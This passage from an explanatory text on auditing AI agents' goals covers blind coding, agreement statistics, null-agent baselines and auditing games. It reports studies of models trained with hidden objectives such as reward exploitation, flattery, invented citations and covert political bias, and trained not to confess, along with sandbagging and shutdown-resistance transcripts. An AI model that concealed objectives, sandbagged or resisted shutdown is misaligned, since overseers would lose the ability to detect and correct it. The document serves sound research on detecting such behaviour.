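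An auditor looking for such patterns needs a list of the cases a hypothesis got wrong and as much other information about each case as possible. Bobu and colleagues' demonstrations show how this can suggest a missing word. Among the paths that people chose to avoid their own bodies, the ones the robot could not explain formed a visible group. They ignored the laptop and took the shortest way around the person. In the maze experiments with the useless key, most of the model's errors led towards the key, which was a similar clue. Concept frustration is a way to look for comparable signs in a network's activations.

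If the auditor compares the errors with 40 irrelevant columns of data, about two will seem related at the usual 5% threshold. A suspected pattern therefore has to recur in new runs. Even a real pattern can come from a lack of skill. If one of the robot's wheels drags, it may always end up too far to the left, whatever it is trying to reach. The observers could check this by seeing how well it drives to a tile when no other tile is available.

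A missing variable doesn't always leave a visible pattern. If the worker had moved the lamp before every run and the observers had recorded only chargers, paint and doors, the misses would have looked random. So the film, or a language model's full transcript, is worth keeping after someone has filled in the columns.

### Coding records without knowing the hypothesis

Anyone can see which tile a robot stopped on, but a person who sorts transcripts may have to decide whether a model that stopped working was resisting a shutdown or trying to accept it. The sorter's expectations can influence that decision. To reduce this influence, auditors can use blind coding, in which people who don't know the hypothesis sort the records according to written rules. Ideally, they also don't know which experimental condition each record came from.

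Observers' expectations can greatly affect what they report about animals. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, describe an old experiment in which students watched flatworms. Some students expected active worms and others expected sluggish ones, although the experimenters had assigned the worms at random. The first group reported an average of 18 movements and 49 turns, and the second group 1 movement and 10 turns.

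Van Wilgenburg and Elgar then looked at published experiments on ants. Researchers generally expect ants from the same nest not to fight, but signs of aggression such as opening the jaws are easy to miss or misread. Aggression between nestmates appeared in 11 of 15 blind experiments but in only 9 of 42 that did not report blinding. The measured difference between how ants treated nestmates and strangers was also twice as large in the second group.

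This comparison can't prove that expectations caused the difference, because the blind experiments may have been better in other ways. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, reduced this problem by matching 83 pairs of similar studies in evolutionary biology. The studies without blinding reported effects about 27% larger on average. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a more direct test, using nerve connections in an animal model of motor neurone disease. An experimenter first analysed slices of tissue without knowing which came from diseased animals, and found no significant difference in the size of the connections. When the same person analysed the slices again, knowing which were which, the connections in diseased tissue appeared about 20% smaller. The experimenter did not know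 that the researchers were studying blinding.

Blinding doesn't always make such a difference. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* combined reviews covering 7,140 comparisons and found no overall effect of blinding. It found a small effect for outcomes based on behaviour but none for the amount of brain tissue damaged by a stroke. So blinding probably matters most when a coder has to interpret what an animal is doing, and a label like "tried to deceive" requires much more interpretation than "the program stopped".

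At least two coders should sort the same records, and the auditor should report how often they agree. A simple percentage can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose each of two coders labels 10 of 100 transcripts "resisted" and the other 90 "complied", and they agree on 88. By chance alone they would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

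kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

Perfect agreement would give a value of 1. Here the coders agreed on only four of the transcripts that either of them labelled "resisted", so the auditor should be reluctant to base a claim about resistance on these labels.

High agreement does not show that the categories are good. The two teams in the shutdown studies could each have had perfect agreement and still reported very different rates of resistance, because their rules differed. Two copies of one AI judge may also agree because they make the same mistakes. It is also hard to hide the hypothesis from coders who read many transcripts about shutdown. The hypothesis would be harder to guess if the auditor mixed in transcripts with a similar conflict about something harmless and let some coders see only the list of actions.

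### Agents without the goal

An analysis that finds goals in every agent is useless, so auditors should also apply their analysis to null agents, which they know lack the goal in question. They put each null agent through exactly the same steps as the agent being audited, including the search for the best hypothesis, and record the scores.

The simplest null agent for the warehouse is a robot that picks a tile at random in every run. Its β for any one goal will be close to 0 on average. But the observers had three goals to choose from, and in about 30% of experiments with 20 runs, at least one of the three goal tiles would get 8 or more stops. Eight stops correspond to a β of about 0.7. The observers should therefore compare yellow's β of 1.3 with the highest β that a random robot gets on any of the three goals, not with 0.

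Random agents are a common baseline in formal measures of goals. MacDermott and colleagues made an increasing share of an agent's moves on a small grid random. Its score for the intended goal fell towards 0, and so did its score for the best goal a computer search could find. This suggests that their search did not find goals in noise. Everitt and colleagues' measure gives a negative score to an agent that does worse than random.

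However, an agent can be completely consistent without pursuing anything the observers would call a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a null model that covers such agents. It picks a policy at random from all possible policies, each of which fixes one action for every state. In the warehouse, this could be a robot that always stops at the second tile from the left. If the observers never changed their arrangement, three out of four such robots would always stop at a marked tile and get a perfect score for seeking yellow, the charger or the door. A comparison with the purely random robot would not reveal this flaw.

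For a trained network, a natural null agent is the same network before training. Flexible alignment maps failed this check because they also matched an algorithm to untrained language models. If the auditor wants to know the effect of further training, the better comparison is the model just before that training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used such a comparison in tests for harmful answers. The untouched model gave none, so the test did not produce false alarms by itself. Versions trained on insecure computer code gave harmful answers between 1.75% and 5.25% of the time, and versions given a different, "educational" kind of training gave them between 4.5% and 8% of the time. The insecure-code versions were therefore not unusual, although comparing them only with the untouched model would seem to implicate the insecure code.

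A null agent can also be too easy to beat. The CoinRun agent collected far more coins than random button-pressing would, but it barely outperformed a program that always moved to the right. The most useful null agents have roughly the same skills as the real agent but lack the goal. For an audit of self-preservation, this might be a model that is equally good at using a computer but has learned to accept every kind of shutdown.

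### Planted goals

None of these tests shows how often auditors are right, because nobody knows the true goals of the agents they normally study. Researchers can measure auditors' accuracy by training a model to have a particular goal and asking auditors who don't know the goal to identify it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors then tried to identify the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

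Human auditing games are hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models and one team of auditors, a sample too small to estimate a detection rate. It also cautions that if a technique works after the auditors have learned the answer, this is only weak evidence that it would have worked beforehand.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. They then trained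 each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a helper model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

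The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of the failures came from the auditor's vocabulary. One set of models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor read summaries that described this directly, but interpreted it as flattery and missed the planted behaviour. The summaries came from Petri, an automated testing program whose default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. When the auditor had these summaries, it asked the target model about a third as many questions as it did without them. In half of these investigations, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation,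 which it almost never considered otherwise.

A tool can also supply a word the auditor needs. One type of model was subtly biased against AI regulation, and the auditor found the bias in only 1 of 16 investigations. When the auditor also had a sparse autoencoder, entries about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in 8 of 16. But sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall.

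These results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour as well as which behaviour they plant. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training can damage a model in ways that affect the tools. They took 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models and trained new versions with the same hidden rules but a gentler method. The original versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled that of the model they came from. The new versions were closer to that model. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more one of the internal tools tended to improve at revealing its rule. A tool may therefore fail such a test because training damaged the model, and it might still work on an ordinary model.

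Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a goal that developed during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

A more basic limit is that the researchers began with an English description of a behaviour, such as "always flatters the user". They generated training data from the description and counted a guess as correct if it meant the same thing. The right answer was therefore always something that people have words for. Finding it is weak evidence of whether auditors could identify a goal without such words, like the maze agents' attraction to high values in the green grid of an image. If auditors often miss goals that fit into a short English sentence, there is little reason to expect them to do better with goals that don't.

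The planted description is only a goal hypothesis, as "reach the coin" was for the CoinRun agent. A model trained on examples of flattery may have learned to praise anyone who shares their work, or to imitate the tone of the examples. An auditor who answered "flattery" would be marked correct even if that word led to wrong predictions in other situations. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models showed the planted behaviours, but used scenarios designed to elicit them.

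Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. For each bias, they compared cases that differed only in whether they mentioned the relevant feature of the patient. This is a useful check that the model responds to that feature and doesn't give the biased answer every time.

Researchers could also plant goals that have no convenient description. For example, they could reward a model for outcomes that a randomly generated formula scores highly, and never show the auditors the formula. The auditors could not succeed by guessing a familiar phrase, so they would have to predict the model's choices in new situations, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but without named facts to choose from.

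### What to report

A reader can judge a goal claim only by knowing which words the auditor started with and what the tests left unexplained. For the warehouse robot, a short report could contain four entries:

- **Vocabulary:** The observers recorded the charger, the yellow paint and nearness to the door. They added brightness after watching the film of the first 20 runs in the new arrangement. They did not record temperature, noise or the condition of the floor.
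- **Rivals tried:** They compared goals based on each of the four recorded features with random choice and with a fixed preference for one tile. They have not tested "is warmest", which would fit equally well because the lamp heats the tile beneath it.
- **Separating cases:** They carried out 20 runs with the charger, the paint and the door at different tiles, then 40 runs with the charger, the paint and the lamp in random places. They never moved the door.
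- **Unexplained remainder:** The robot did not go to the best-lit tile in 2 of the last 40 runs. In both of those runs, a forklift was parked beside that tile.

The list of rivals should include the ones that failed, since a good score means less if the observers tried 1,000 predicates to get it. The remainder should include details of the individual runs as well as their number. The detail about the forklift gives the observers something to move in the next test, whereas "38 out of 40" alone suggests a robot that occasionally slips.
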